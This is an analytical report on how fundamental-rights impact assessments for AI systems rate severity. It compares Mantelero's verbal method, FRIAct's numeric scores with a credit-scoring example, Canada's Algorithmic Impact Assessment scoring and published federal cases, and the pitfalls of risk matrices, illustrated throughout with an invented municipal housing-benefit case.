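Other parameters already depend on a judgement of severity. "Instructions in the law" relies on a legislator's view of how serious a breach is. The GDPR, for instance, has a basic maximum fine of €20 million for breaches of its main principles and €10 million for many breaches of organisational duties. Malgieri and Santos admit that such limits also reflect other aims, such as deterrence. The three perception parameters depend on how severe other people think the breach is. Using a survey to find out isn't strictly circular, because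 a survey is a real measurement, but it measures opinions that may rest on poor information. A tenant who wrongly believes that the refusal was correct, for example, has no grievance to report. To gauge society's view, an assessor may have to rely on experts, and Malgieri and Santos concede that this can simply pass the problem to somebody else.

The ratings have a similar weakness. No threshold separates a medium delay from a high one, so two assessors could agree that payments arrived three months late and still rate the duration differently. The proposal improves on a vague question by breaking it into smaller ones, some of which have factual answers. But the assessor still has to decide what counts as "high", which is the same kind of judgement as deciding what counts as "grave".

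Under this method, measuring an interference also starts with the yes-or-no question of whether a specific legal rule was breached. If all the city's refusals were legally correct, but its threatening letters frightened other tenants away from claiming money they had a right to, an assessor who found no breach in the letters might never assess the consequences.

Malgieri and Santos give no rule for combining the 13 ratings. They call the parameters "cumulative and additive", but also write that severity isn't a straightforward calculation and that the assessor must look at the interference as a whole. Adding the ratings would risk double counting, because reversibility and duration appear under both the breach and its consequences, and scope overlaps with scale. The parameter for multiple breaches can also inflate a minor fault. In their example, a company that fails to tell people they can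 withdraw their consent breaches at least four provisions of the GDPR.

### Mantelero's method: ratings in words

Mantelero's method keeps the word "gravity" and tries to make its use more rigorous. The Catalan data protection authority based its FRIA model on this method, and the *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* turns that model into a form that also covers the data protection assessment. The rights assessment takes up only the last five of the form's 64 pages.

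An assessor begins with a questionnaire on the system and its setting and identifies the rights at stake. For each right, the assessor then rates four things on a scale of four levels, from low to very high:

- **Probability:** how likely the harm is.
- **Exposure:** how much of the population concerned it could affect.
- **Gravity:** how serious the harm would be for those people.
- **Effort:** how hard it would be to overcome the harm and reverse its effects.

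One table combines probability and exposure into likelihood, a second combines gravity and effort into severity, and a third combines likelihood and severity into an overall impact. Each right gets its own impact level, with no numerical score and no average across rights. The assessor then plans measures to reduce the risks.

In the city, the right to social and housing assistance might be rated very high and data protection low. The method never merges the ratings, so the low one can't pull the high one down. This matters when one system affects many rights, as often happens. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, gives the example of companion robots for schoolchildren, which could affect education, the rights of the child, freedom of thought, and cultural and linguistic diversity. A robot that does badly on one of these shouldn't look acceptable just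 because it does well on the other three.

That May 2026 note adapts the method for the ethics review of projects under Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. It contains separate questionnaires for researchers and reviewers, a catalogue of possible effects, and a worked example. It is advice from an expert panel, not official EU guidance, though Mantelero describes the method as aligned with the AI Act.

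Rating exposure relative to a population avoids the distortions of absolute numbers, but the assessor has to choose the population. An assessor who chooses all the city's claimants could in good faith record low exposure and overlook those with irregular pay, who receive most of the wrong refusals.

Gravity remains the weakest part of the assessment. According to Malgieri and Santos, Mantelero breaks it down into the intensity of the violation, its consequences and its duration, but does not develop these elements much further. Instead, Mantelero relies on experts who know the case law and the literature, and accepts ranges of risk in place of precise measurements. This fairly describes what lawyers can do, but it makes the quality of an assessment depend heavily on who carries it out, and a small town may not have anyone suitable.

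### FRIAct: scores from 1 to 100

*Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* (Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, 2025) presents FRIAct, which gives each right a number. Seven of the paper's ten authors work for Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, and the worked example is a tool for granting loans.

One of the method's two parts is a questionnaire in which each answer about the system's design carries a risk level from 1 to 10. The assessor averages these levels within each section and then averages the section results. Some answers stop the assessment at once, such as an answer that nobody can override the system's decisions or that nobody could correct unfair behaviour if it emerged.

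In the matrix, the assessor rates each right separately. MediaLaws' *Questions proposal* (2025), a supplement to the paper, helps with questions on each article of the Charter. The ratings again run from 1 to 10, and the assessor combines them as follows:

Severity = (intensity + effort of remediation) / 2

Matrix score = severity × probability of occurrence

Final score = 0.3 × questionnaire result + 0.7 × matrix score

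Before the system goes into use, the probability is the likelihood rating. Afterwards, it is the mean of the likelihood rating and a "robustness" rating, which is 10 minus the system's accuracy in tenths. An accuracy of 80% gives a robustness rating of 2. The questionnaire result goes into the final formula on a scale of 100.

A system passes for a given right if its final score is below 50. From 50 up to 75, the organisation must take further measures and repeat the assessment. At 75 or more, the organisation can't develop the system as planned. Cosentini and colleagues call the 30/70 weights "of course arbitrary" and say the same of the thresholds.

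| | Mantelero's method | FRIAct |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Four levels in words | 1 to 10 |
| Severity | A table combines gravity and effort | The mean of intensity and effort |
| Likelihood | A table combines probability and exposure | A rating, later averaged with robustness |
| People affected | Rated as exposure | No separate rating |
| Result for each right | A level | A score up to 100, partly from the questionnaire |
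| Decision | Expert judgement and a plan of measures | Two fixed thresholds |

Neither method averages across rights. They differ more in whose effort they rate. The Catalan template rates the effort needed to overcome the harm, while FRIAct rates the demand on the organisation's resources, from "existing resources suffice" to remedies so expensive that they may not be feasible. On FRIAct's scale, a wrong refusal would rate as low effort even after an eviction, because the city can easily correct the refusal itself.

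### The LoanLens example

LoanLens is a fictitious credit-scoring tool. A machine-learning system scores each applicant, and a chatbot lets a bank employee see the score and ask about the applicant's documents. The employee makes the decision and can overrule the score. The questionnaire gives a result of 3.1, or 31 on the scale of 100. MediaLaws' *Pre-Deployment Matrix*, another supplement, contains ratings for nine rights, four of which show the full range of results:

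| Right | Intensity | Effort | Severity | Likelihood | Matrix score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | 10 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Family and professional life | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 12.8 |
| Rights of the elderly | 7 | 2 | 4.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 12.45 |
| Liberty and security | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 12.1 |

The severity figures for all nine rights are simple means of intensity and effort of remediation, as the formula requires. Cosentini and colleagues gave human dignity the highest possible intensity (10) because they regard a wrongful refusal of a loan as a severe violation of it. The effort of remediation is low (2), so the severity is 6. Scores of 6 for both intensity and effort would give the same severity, as would a negligible harm (2) that is nearly impossible to put right (10).

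The two ratings for dignity are also hard to reconcile. On FRIAct's scale, an intensity of 9 or 10 means a profound and possibly irreversible impact, and an effort of 1 or 2 means that minimal corrective action is enough. Both can be true only if effort refers to correcting the bank's decision and intensity refers to the effect on the applicant's life.

Multiplying by a likelihood of 1 leaves the matrix score at 6. Cosentini and colleagues attribute both the low likelihood and the low effort to strong human oversight, since an employee can catch an error before it reaches the applicant. Oversight also gets the best possible rating in the questionnaire, so a single safeguard lowers the final score in three places. The bank should count it only once, even if employees do catch most errors. The example contains no evidence of how often they would, and an employee who can overrule scores may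 still accept nearly all of them.

How much difference does the averaging make? Changing the ratings for dignity gives an idea:

| Ratings for human dignity | Severity | Likelihood | Final score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 6 | 1 | 13.5 | Pass |
| Effort raised to 10 | 10 | 1 | 16.3 | Pass |
| Likelihood raised to 9 | 6 | 9 | 47.1 | Pass |
| Likelihood 10 and the worst questionnaire result | 6 | 10 | 72 | Further measures |
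| Effort and likelihood raised to 10 | 10 | 10 | 79.3 | Stop |

With an effort of 2, the score for dignity stays below 75, whatever the likelihood and the questionnaire result. So if an organisation can easily reverse its decisions, the formula will not stop its system, even if the system is almost certain to cause the gravest violations. Only an answer that blocks the assessment could stop it.

The third row assumes a questionnaire result of 3.1, but a system that was almost certain to cause wrongful refusals would probably do worse, and a result of 4.1 would lift the score just above 50. But the second row shows that a better measure of severity wouldn't be enough on its own. Even if severity equalled the higher of the two ratings, so that ease of repair could not offset intensity, dignity would score 16.3 because of the low likelihood.

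The questionnaire also has more influence than its 30% weight suggests. It contributes 9.3 of the 13.5 points for dignity and the same 9.3 points for every other right. Most of each score therefore does not depend on the right being assessed, and the nine final scores lie within 1.4 points of each other.

After deployment, the robustness rating of 2 raises the matrix score for dignity from 6 to 9, and the final score rises to 18.6. More than half of that increase comes from an extra questionnaire section on ownership and control. If the credit model were right only half the time and the other ratings stayed the same, the robustness rating would be 5 and dignity would score 24.9, which is still a comfortable pass. FRIAct's thresholds would allow such a model, although the bank's own rules would exclude it because they require at least 80% accuracy.

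The choice of rights may matter more than any of these calculations, because a bank could follow every formula correctly and still leave out the rights its customers would be most likely to complain about. The matrix for LoanLens has no rows for privacy, data protection, non-discrimination or the right to an effective remedy. Yet Cosentini and colleagues name foreigners, women and people with disabilities as groups that could suffer from biased scoring, and their summary lists privacy and non-discrimination among the rights the matrix covers. The matrix does include the right to liberty and security, on the grounds that people need money to feel secure and free, but MediaLaws explains that right mainly in terms of arrest, detention and deportation.

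The city would do well under FRIAct too. Its score for housing assistance would be 21.9, assuming the same questionnaire result as LoanLens, an intensity of 10 for a lost home, an effort of 2 for correcting the file and a likelihood of 3 for "unlikely". If the city instead rated the effort of rehousing a family, at 9, the score would be 29.25. The formula doesn't include the number of claimants, so the score would be the same for 40 lost homes or 4,000, as long as the likelihood rating stayed at 3.

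### For and against numbers

Malgieri and Santos trace the dispute about numbers to two bodies of writing. Douglas Hubbard argues in a book for managers that people can measure anything, even intangibles. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry warns of the "seductions of quantification" in work on human rights.

One reason to use numbers is to set priorities. An organisation with nine rights to protect and a limited budget needs to know where to start, and rating all nine "high" does not help it decide. A scale of 100 can in principle separate them, but in LoanLens it mostly does not, because five of the nine rights share the top score of 13.5.

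Numbers should also make assessments more consistent. Two branches of a bank that enter the same ratings in FRIAct will get the same result, while experts working from general impressions might disagree. But the ratings themselves can vary between assessors. For a system that learns from data, the questionnaire allows any risk level from 4 to 10, so two people can tick the same box and enter very different numbers.

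The best argument for numbers is probably that outsiders can check them. The post-deployment matrix for LoanLens gives family and professional life a severity of 5, a probability of 1.5 and a matrix score of 6.75, although the correct product is 7.5. This small error does not change the outcome, but any reader with the table can find it. Readers can likewise see that human oversight is used three times and that the threshold cannot be reached. If an expert panel had written "moderate" after a private discussion, nobody could have traced how oversight affected the result.

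Rating severity in words instead of numbers doesn't remove the compromises. Mantelero's severity table still needs an entry for very high gravity combined with low effort, and whoever fills it in decides how far easy repair can make up for a grave harm. But unlike a mean, a table lets its designer rate severity as very high whenever gravity is very high, and count effort only for less serious harms.

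The main objection to scores is that they look more exact than the judgements behind them. A final score of 12.45 for the rights of the elderly rests on an intensity rating of 7, which Cosentini and colleagues justify in a few sentences, and on weights they describe as arbitrary. The decimals come from the arithmetic, but a reader who sees 12.45 for one right and 12.8 for another could easily think the method had detected a difference between them, when the assessors had only chosen 7 for the first and 8 for the second.

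Scores also make it tempting to trade one right for another. Suppose the city could reduce wrong refusals among people with irregular pay by collecting their full bank records. The score for housing assistance might fall by 15 points and the score for data protection rise by 15. Nothing in the method shows that 15 points of data protection are worth 15 points of housing assistance. A court would ask whether the city needed all those records and whether a less intrusive method would do. The Catalan template includes a question about less intrusive methods, which a comparison of scores would leave out.

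Some rights allow no trade-offs. FRIAct's matrix has a row for the prohibition of torture, with the same pass mark as every other right. A system with the same questionnaire result as LoanLens, rated 10 for intensity, 10 for effort and 5 for likelihood, would score 44.3 and pass, although a likelihood of 5 means that the harm could happen regularly under certain conditions. Other laws would forbid such a system, and Cosentini and colleagues offer their thresholds only as a starting point. Still, a common pass mark implies that every right has a tolerable level of violation, which is what defenders of the rights-based view feared when lawmakers began to write about risks to rights.

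A city could keep most of the advantages of numbers by using them for things it can count. For housing assistance, it would report the number of wrong refusals, delays and lost homes, then rate the gravity of the effects in words and give its reasons. It would correct every unlawful refusal it found, whatever the rating, and use the ratings only to decide what to fix first. An auditor could check the counts and dispute the reasons. However, the city would have no single figure to compare with another city's, and a government that has to sort hundreds of systems may not accept that.

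## How Canada's questionnaire turns answers into an impact level

Many answers in Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) are worth points. The points add up to a score, which determines which of four impact levels applies, and the level determines the duties of the federal department that completed the questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which makes the AIA compulsory, covers any technology that assists or replaces human judgement in decisions about clients, so a department has to do the assessment whether the technology is a neural network or a simple set of rules.

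The directive doesn't bind the city in the invented case, but the city could still use the tool, which the government publishes under an open licence.

### From answers to a score

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, official guidance dated 28 May 2026, describes a questionnaire with 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions. The risk questions fall into six areas:

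| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | |

The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points, with 10 for consultations and 67 for measures such as audit trails, bias tests and privacy protection. A department that scores at least 80% of the maximum, which takes 62 points, deducts 15% from its raw impact score. It deducts nothing if it scores lower, and scoring higher doesn't increase the deduction. A department that consults nobody can still earn the deduction, because the other measures are worth 67 points.

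Written as a formula, the calculation is:

Current score = raw impact score × 0.85, if the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum

Current score = raw impact score, otherwise

Percentage = 100 × current score / 169

| Level | Official description | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little to no impact | 0 to 25 |
| II | Moderate impact | 26 to 50 |
| III | High impact | 51 to 75 |
| IV | Very high impact | 76 to 100 |

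A raw score of 88 is 52% of the maximum, which is Level III. With 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 74.8, or 44%, which is Level II. The deduction has the same effect on any raw score from 87 to 99, and it moves raw scores of 129 to 149 from Level IV to Level III. The guidance gives no rounding rule for scores between two bands, such as 85 points (50.3%).

Despite the term "impact level", most of the available points are for things other than a system's effects on people. A project with all 52 points in the impact area and none elsewhere would reach only 31%, or Level II, so even the worst possible effects on people cannot produce a "high impact" rating without points from other areas. A project with no impact points and the maximum everywhere else would reach 69%, or Level III. Neither project is realistic, since a system that can ruin lives usually handles personal data and scores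 points for that too.

### What each level requires

The main duties in the 2023 text of the directive are as follows:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published details of the system | As Level III |
| Final decision | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A human must decide | A human must decide |
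| Explanation | A general one, published | An individual one for each refusal | As Level II | As Level II |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

From Level II upward, a department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. According to its *Progress on AI in government*, the Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025, after the directive's fourth review. The 2026 guidance still lists peer review and human involvement among the duties that increase with the impact level.

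The boundary between Levels II and III probably matters most to clients, because at Levels I and II software may refuse a claim without any official looking at the file.

The 15% deduction depends on measures that a department reports in the questionnaire, before it receives an impact level. The guidance's statement that implementing measures "does not alter the impact level assigned to a project" refers to the duties in the table, which the department takes on after it receives a level. A Level III project therefore stays at Level III after its peer review, until the department fills in a new AIA.

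From Level II upward, departments must carry out a Gender-based Analysis Plus, a study of how a system affects people who differ in sex, age, ethnicity, disability and other respects. Doing such an analysis of the data also earns mitigation points in the new AIA. A department could fulfil its Level III duties, report them in the new AIA and drop to Level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. This might be reasonable if the measures had reduced the risk, but removing the human could bring the risk back.

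### The questions on reversibility, duration and rights

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the current questions but doesn't list points. In the source code that the government publishes, each answer's label ends with its weight, so an answer labelled "item1-3" adds 3 points. Departments' published results also show the points for each answer they chose. The results discussed below all come from version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire, which had a maximum raw score of 126.

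One question reads "Are the impacts resulting from the decision reversible?" Others concern how long the impacts could last and what the decision could do to people's rights or freedoms. Each has four possible answers:

| Points in version 0.10.0 | Reversibility | Duration | Effect on rights or freedoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reversible | Brief | Little to no impact |
| 2 | Likely reversible | Months, with some lingering effects | Moderate impact |
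| 3 | Difficult to reverse | Years | High impact |
| 4 | Irreversible | Perpetual | Very high impact |

The published results show the weights of 1 and 2. The weights of 3 and 4 are inferences, but the impact area's maximum of 42 points in that version is consistent with the highest answer to each such question being worth 4.

An irreversible decision adds 3 more points than a reversible one. A system gets 4 points if it connects to another IT system, and another 4 if it takes data from several sources. Changing all three answers in the table from best to worst adds 9 points, or 7% of the maximum score, while each impact level covers about 25% of it.

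The directive gives reversibility much more prominence. It describes the effects of Level I decisions as often "reversible and brief" and those of Level IV decisions as often "irreversible and perpetual". An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* presented reversibility and duration as the criteria that distinguish the levels. The scoring never matched that description, because an irreversible and perpetual decision got 8 of 126 points for those two features. The 2026 edition more accurately lists them among several factors that affect the level.

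A small change in wording may also affect the answers. In version 0.10.0, departments rated the impact a decision "will likely" have on rights, but they now rate the impact it "could" have. An assessor who thinks evictions are possible but rare might have chosen "little to no impact" under the old wording, and could justify "very high impact" under the new one.

### Three federal assessments

| | Employment Insurance | Pay assistant | Work permits |
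|---|---|---|---|
| Raw impact score | 30 | 54 | 52 |
| Points from the data questions | 18 | 31 | 22 |
| Points for reversibility, duration and rights together | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Mitigation score, out of 46 | 29 | 38 | 35 |
| Current score | 30 | 46 | 52 |
| Level | I | II | II |

The data questions accounted for between 42% and 60% of each project's raw score. The three projects differed by one point in total on reversibility, duration and rights.

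**Employment Insurance** is Canada's federal benefit for people who lose their jobs. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* cover a model that sorts a backlog of claims awaiting recalculation. About 300,000 recalculations arise each year. The model predicts whether each one would raise, lower or not change the benefit, so that the department can close claims with no expected change.

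The department answered that impacts would be reversible and brief, with little to no effect on rights. It justified these answers with a paragraph about reducing the backlog and repeated that paragraph word for word under equality and dignity. The paragraph doesn't explain how an underpaid claimant would get the missing money.

The department identifies the worst case, in which the model marks a claim as unchanged when the claimant should receive more. Staff check random samples and will recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it. But a department doesn't have to notify anyone about a Level I system, so a claimant may have no reason to ask.

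A single answer kept this project at Level I. The department judged that its clients were not particularly vulnerable and answered "no." A "yes" would have added 3 points, raising the score to 33, or 26%, and requiring peer review and notice to clients.

**The pay assistant.** Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC) did answer "yes" to that question, about public servants with pay problems. PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* covers an AI assistant that advises staff working on a backlog of pay cases more than a year old. The department called the impacts "likely reversible" and brief because staff can amend an incorrect transaction. Amending a transaction reverses the decision, but not necessarily its effects on the employee. PSPC also reported planning no recourse process for clients who want to challenge a decision.

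It rated the effect on health and well-being as moderate, explaining that the assistant would spare staff dull tasks and make their jobs more satisfying. The form refers only to "impacts", so this expected benefit added a point to the risk score.

PSPC got the 15% deduction while the project was still in its design phase, when the mitigation questions are about plans. It received 2 points for promising to test the data for bias, the same number Employment and Social Development Canada received for already having a process to do so. Departments must repeat the AIA before a system goes into production, which should reveal any promises they haven't kept. PSPC's project would have been at Level II even without the deduction.

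An earlier edition of PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* covered the same assistant when it ran on synthetic data (artificial records), and the raw score was also 54. PSPC later reused its explanation of why the assistant would not harm rights, changing only "synthetic data" to "production data".

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses two rule-based tools to identify routine work permit applications from people already in the country. According to IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), the tools can find an applicant eligible but cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal, and officers make every final decision.

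IRCC answered that the stakes of the decisions were very high, which added 4 points. It then rated the effects on rights, dignity, well-being and economic interests as "little to no impact" because the tools cannot refuse an application. The stakes answer seems to be about the permit decision, while the others are about what the tools contribute to it. The form refers to "the decision" throughout, so both readings are possible. IRCC called the impacts reversible because refused applicants have 90 days to reapply and can go to the Federal Court.

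The choice of reading did not change the level. If IRCC had rated all four effects as high, the score would have risen by 8 points to 60, or 48%, which is still Level II.

IRCC's reasoning works for refusals but overlooks applicants whom the tools fail to recognise as routine, who may wait longer than others with similar files. The 2025 questionnaire addresses this gap. Departments must now consider whether people could suffer because the tool was not applied to them, and rate the impact of wrongly including or overlooking someone.

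### When the department doesn't know

The Treasury Board Secretariat instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But it is lenient for risk questions, because a department that has never studied whether its errors can be reversed would answer "reversible".

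In version 0.10.0, six questions asked about reversibility, duration and effects on rights, dignity, well-being and economic interests. The lowest answers totaled 6 points and the highest 24, so someone who chose the lowest answers because they didn't know the system's effects could reduce its score by up to 14% of the maximum.

The 2025 questionnaire has an "unsure" option for some questions, such as whether the training data represent the clients, but not for these six. The instruction is defensible on practical grounds for the first AIA, because departments complete it at the start of the design phase, when many answers are unknown, and assuming the worst could push harmless projects into the upper levels. The argument is much weaker for the second AIA, just before production. If unknown answers received the highest score at that stage, departments would have a reason to find out the correct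 ones.

### Scoring the housing-benefit case

The city's system can be scored with the weights of version 0.10.0, treating the city as a federal department. The calculation assumes these answers outside the six questions:

- **Project, 15 points:** the service would be slow without the system (2), the area attracts intense scrutiny (3), clients are vulnerable (3), the stakes are very high (4) and the system replaces staff (3). The last weight is a guess, because none of the three departments reported a major effect on staff.
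- **Algorithm, 6 points:** the software is secret and hard to explain, which gives the maximum for this area.
- **Decision, 1 point:** the system decides on social assistance.
- **Data, 22 points:** the answers are the same as IRCC's.
- **Impact, 13 points:** the system is fully automated (4), exercises discretion (4), comes from outside developers (4) and has little effect on the environment (1).

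These add up to 57. The remaining points depend on whom the assessor has in mind:

| | Effects never studied | Typical late payment | Eviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Duration | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rights and freedoms | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Equality, dignity, privacy, autonomy | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Health and well-being | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Economic interests | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Other answers | 57 | 57 | 57 |
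| Raw impact score | 63 | 68 | 79 |
| Percentage of 126 | 50% | 54% | 63% |
| Level without the deduction | II | III | III |
| Level with the deduction | II | II | III |

A city that never studied the effects of its refusals would be at Level II with no safeguards. A city that studied them but considered only the typical late payment would start at Level III and could reach Level II with enough mitigation points. At Level II, the software could keep refusing claims on its own. Only a city that considered the 40 evictions would need a human to make the final decision regardless of its safeguards. So although reversibility and rights carry little weight in the score, they can determine the level of a system near a boundary.

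As in FRIAct, the number of people harmed doesn't enter the calculation, and neither does the clerks' record. The 2025 questionnaire has a question about what proportion of clients a department applies its system to, but none about how many people that is or how often the system is wrong.

### Changes between versions

The government has revised the questionnaire several times. An archived version, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, had around 57 questions. A later version, copied in the ADR Association's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, had 48 risk questions and 33 mitigation questions. Those numbers then rose to 51 and 34, and are now 65 and 41.

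| Area | Earlier maximum | Maximum in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 27 | 22 |
| System | 0 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 6 | 15 |
| Decision | 7 | 8 |
| Impact | 42 | 52 |
| Data | 44 | 55 |
| Raw impact score | 126 | 169 |
| Mitigation score | 46 | 77 |

The system and algorithm areas' combined share of the raw maximum grew from 5% to 19%, while the impact area's share fell from 33% to 31%. A raw score of 65 used to mean Level III (52%) and would now mean Level II (38%). The same project would also collect points from the added questions, so this change doesn't make the new version more lenient.

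Levels from different years aren't comparable, although the percentage bands have stayed the same. When the questions change, a project can change level even if nobody has altered the software. If the number of Level III projects rose between 2024 and 2027, a reader couldn't tell whether departments had bought riskier systems or were answering different questions.

New questions can also change how a department describes its system. One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* appears to be an earlier assessment of the Employment Insurance model. In it, the department answered that the system would replace a human decision, which scored 3 points. In the later assessment, it chose "partial automation", which scored 2. The department may have redesigned the system, or the new options may have fit the system better.

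Comparing projects fairly over time would require scoring old ones again with the current questions. The published results would help, because they list each answer with its points, but they lack answers to questions the government added later.

### Critics and designers

*AI Governance on the Ground*, Kaye's (2024) report for the World Privacy Forum, a research group, warns that scores from such tools can create risks when people misread them or lack guidance on using them. In Canada's tool, Treasury Board staff set the weight of each question by judging its importance relative to the others. The tool also relies on self-assessment, and Benoit Deshaies, who helps to run the AIA, acknowledged to Kaye that the quality of assessments varies. IT departments often completed the early ones, and Deshaies suggested that technical staff may lack the background in law and human rights to do this well.

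The researcher Christian Sandvig raised a more basic objection in testimony on openparliament.ca, arguing that impact assessments assume people can foresee harms. Many scandals involved results that nobody wanted and that would have been hard to predict. The objection seems only partly right for the housing case. A clerk could probably have predicted trouble with irregular pay slips, but the questionnaire would reveal this only if somebody consulted the clerk.

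The tool's designers can reasonably reply to part of this criticism that the AIA sets proportionate duties and does not measure harm. Dawn Hall, Deshaies's colleague, told Kaye that the scoring is a way to match the strictness of the requirements to the level of risk. On this view, it makes sense to weight the data questions heavily, because a system that combines personal data from five sources needs more testing and documentation than one that uses a single source, even if a typical error does little damage.

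The reply is less convincing for duties that protect people from serious harm, especially the rule that a human must make the final decision. Whether that rule is needed depends on what happens to someone who is wrongly refused, which has little to do with how many databases the system uses. The official labels, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", also make the level look like a measure of harm.

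Peer review is an outside check on the answers. For example, IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* describes how data scientists from another department set out to validate IRCC's assessment. But peer review is required only from Level II, so a department that underestimates its risks enough to score Level I avoids the review that might have found the mistake.

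In an early account of the tool, *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, Corriveau called scoring "our greatest challenge" and reported that the team had developed two scoring systems, neither of them optimal. At that time, the team planned to score each answer in five separate categories, including the impact on individuals, businesses and communities. The areas could still be reported separately. In the housing case, this would show that the assessor who considers evictions gives the system 35 of the 42 points in the impact area, or 83%, compared with 63% overall.

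Lawyers have found the published documents useful for reasons other than the score. William Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, has criticised the AIA process but relies on IRCC's assessments as the main public source on the systems that affect clients. Tao and other lawyers learned from a Gender-based Analysis Plus, which IRCC published alongside one assessment, that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the department sorts applicants.

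## Multiplying probability by severity

Canada's questionnaire adds up points and doesn't ask how often a system makes mistakes. Risk assessors in fields such as insurance and engineering often start with that question, then multiply the probability of each harm by its severity. FRIAct multiplies ratings from 1 to 10 in the same way. Multiplication makes sense for real quantities, but it can mislead badly when the numbers are only ranks.

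### Expected harm

The expected harm of a system is a sum over all the outcomes it might produce:

Expected harm = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + pₙmₙ

Multiplying the probability of an outcome, p, by its magnitude, m, gives the average harm per claim or per year over many repetitions.

To add late payments to evictions, the city needs a common unit. If a late payment counts as 1 and an eviction as w, the system's expected harm is 1,960 + 40w a year. Suppose the clerks' 3,000 wrong refusals led to only 10 evictions, because tenants could argue their case at the counter. The clerks' expected harm would be 2,990 + 10w.

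| Weight of an eviction (w) | Clerks | System | Less expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,090 | 2,360 | System |
| 34 | 3,330 | 3,320 | System, barely |
| 100 | 3,990 | 5,960 | Clerks |

The choice between clerks and software depends on whether an eviction is more than about 34 times as bad as a late payment, and that ratio has no established value. Money is the usual common unit, but the European Commission found no way to put a price on fundamental rights when it prepared the AI Act. The city could ask tenants how long a delay they would accept to avoid an eviction, though people with savings would probably answer differently from people without.

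The formula also needs usable frequencies. A count of 40 evictions in one year is fairly informative, since it fits a long-run average of about 29 to 54 if only chance varies from year to year. The frequency of an event that has never happened is much harder to estimate. If the city has not leaked its claimants' bank records in ten years, the usual 95% standard rules out only yearly probabilities above about 26%. The yearly probability could still be one in five or one in a million.

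### The risk matrix

A risk matrix avoids both requirements. It is a grid with probability ranked along one side and severity along the other, often from 1 to 5. The assessor picks a rank for each and either reads a colour from the grid or multiplies the two ranks.

Suppose the city divides probability into five equal ranks, from 20% or less at rank 1 to more than 80% at rank 5. Each severity rank represents ten times the loss of the rank below, from 1,000 at rank 1 to 10 million at rank 5.

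| Risk in one year | Probability | Loss | Ranks | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A printing fault delays some letters | 90% | 1,000 | 5 × 1 | 5 | 900 |
| The city leaks all its bank records | 10% | 10 million | 1 × 5 | 5 | 1,000,000 |

Both risks score 5, but the expected loss from the leak is more than a thousand times that from the other risk. Each step up in severity multiplies the loss by ten but adds only 1 to the rank, so the ranks hide most of the difference.

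Better bands help, but multiplying the ranks can still put risks in the wrong order. Suppose the probability ranks also rise in tenfold steps, from 1 in 10,000 (rank 1) to near certainty (rank 5). Risks with ranks 5 × 1, 3 × 3 and 1 × 5 then all have an expected loss of about 1,000, yet they score 5, 9 and 5. A risk with ranks 2 × 3 has an expected loss of only 100 but scores 6, which puts it above two risks that are ten times as large. The ranks on such scales act like exponents, so adding them would give the right order.

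Few risk matrices have scales this regular. Britain's National Risk Register gives each likelihood category a range five times as high as the one below, but its impact scale is ordinal, so neither adding nor multiplying the likelihood and impact ranks would give the expected harm.

Cox (2008) analyzed risk matrices mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It can give identical ratings to very different risks, which Cox calls "range compression", and it can rate the smaller of two risks higher. The categories are also a poor basis for deciding which countermeasures to fund, because they don't show how much risk each one would remove.

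A matrix can do worse than a coin toss on risks whose probability falls as their severity rises. The next table uses a two-by-two matrix to show why. Probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. The matrix rates a risk as low if both values are low and as medium if exactly one is high.

| Risk | Probability | Severity | Expected harm | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
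| A | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| C | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

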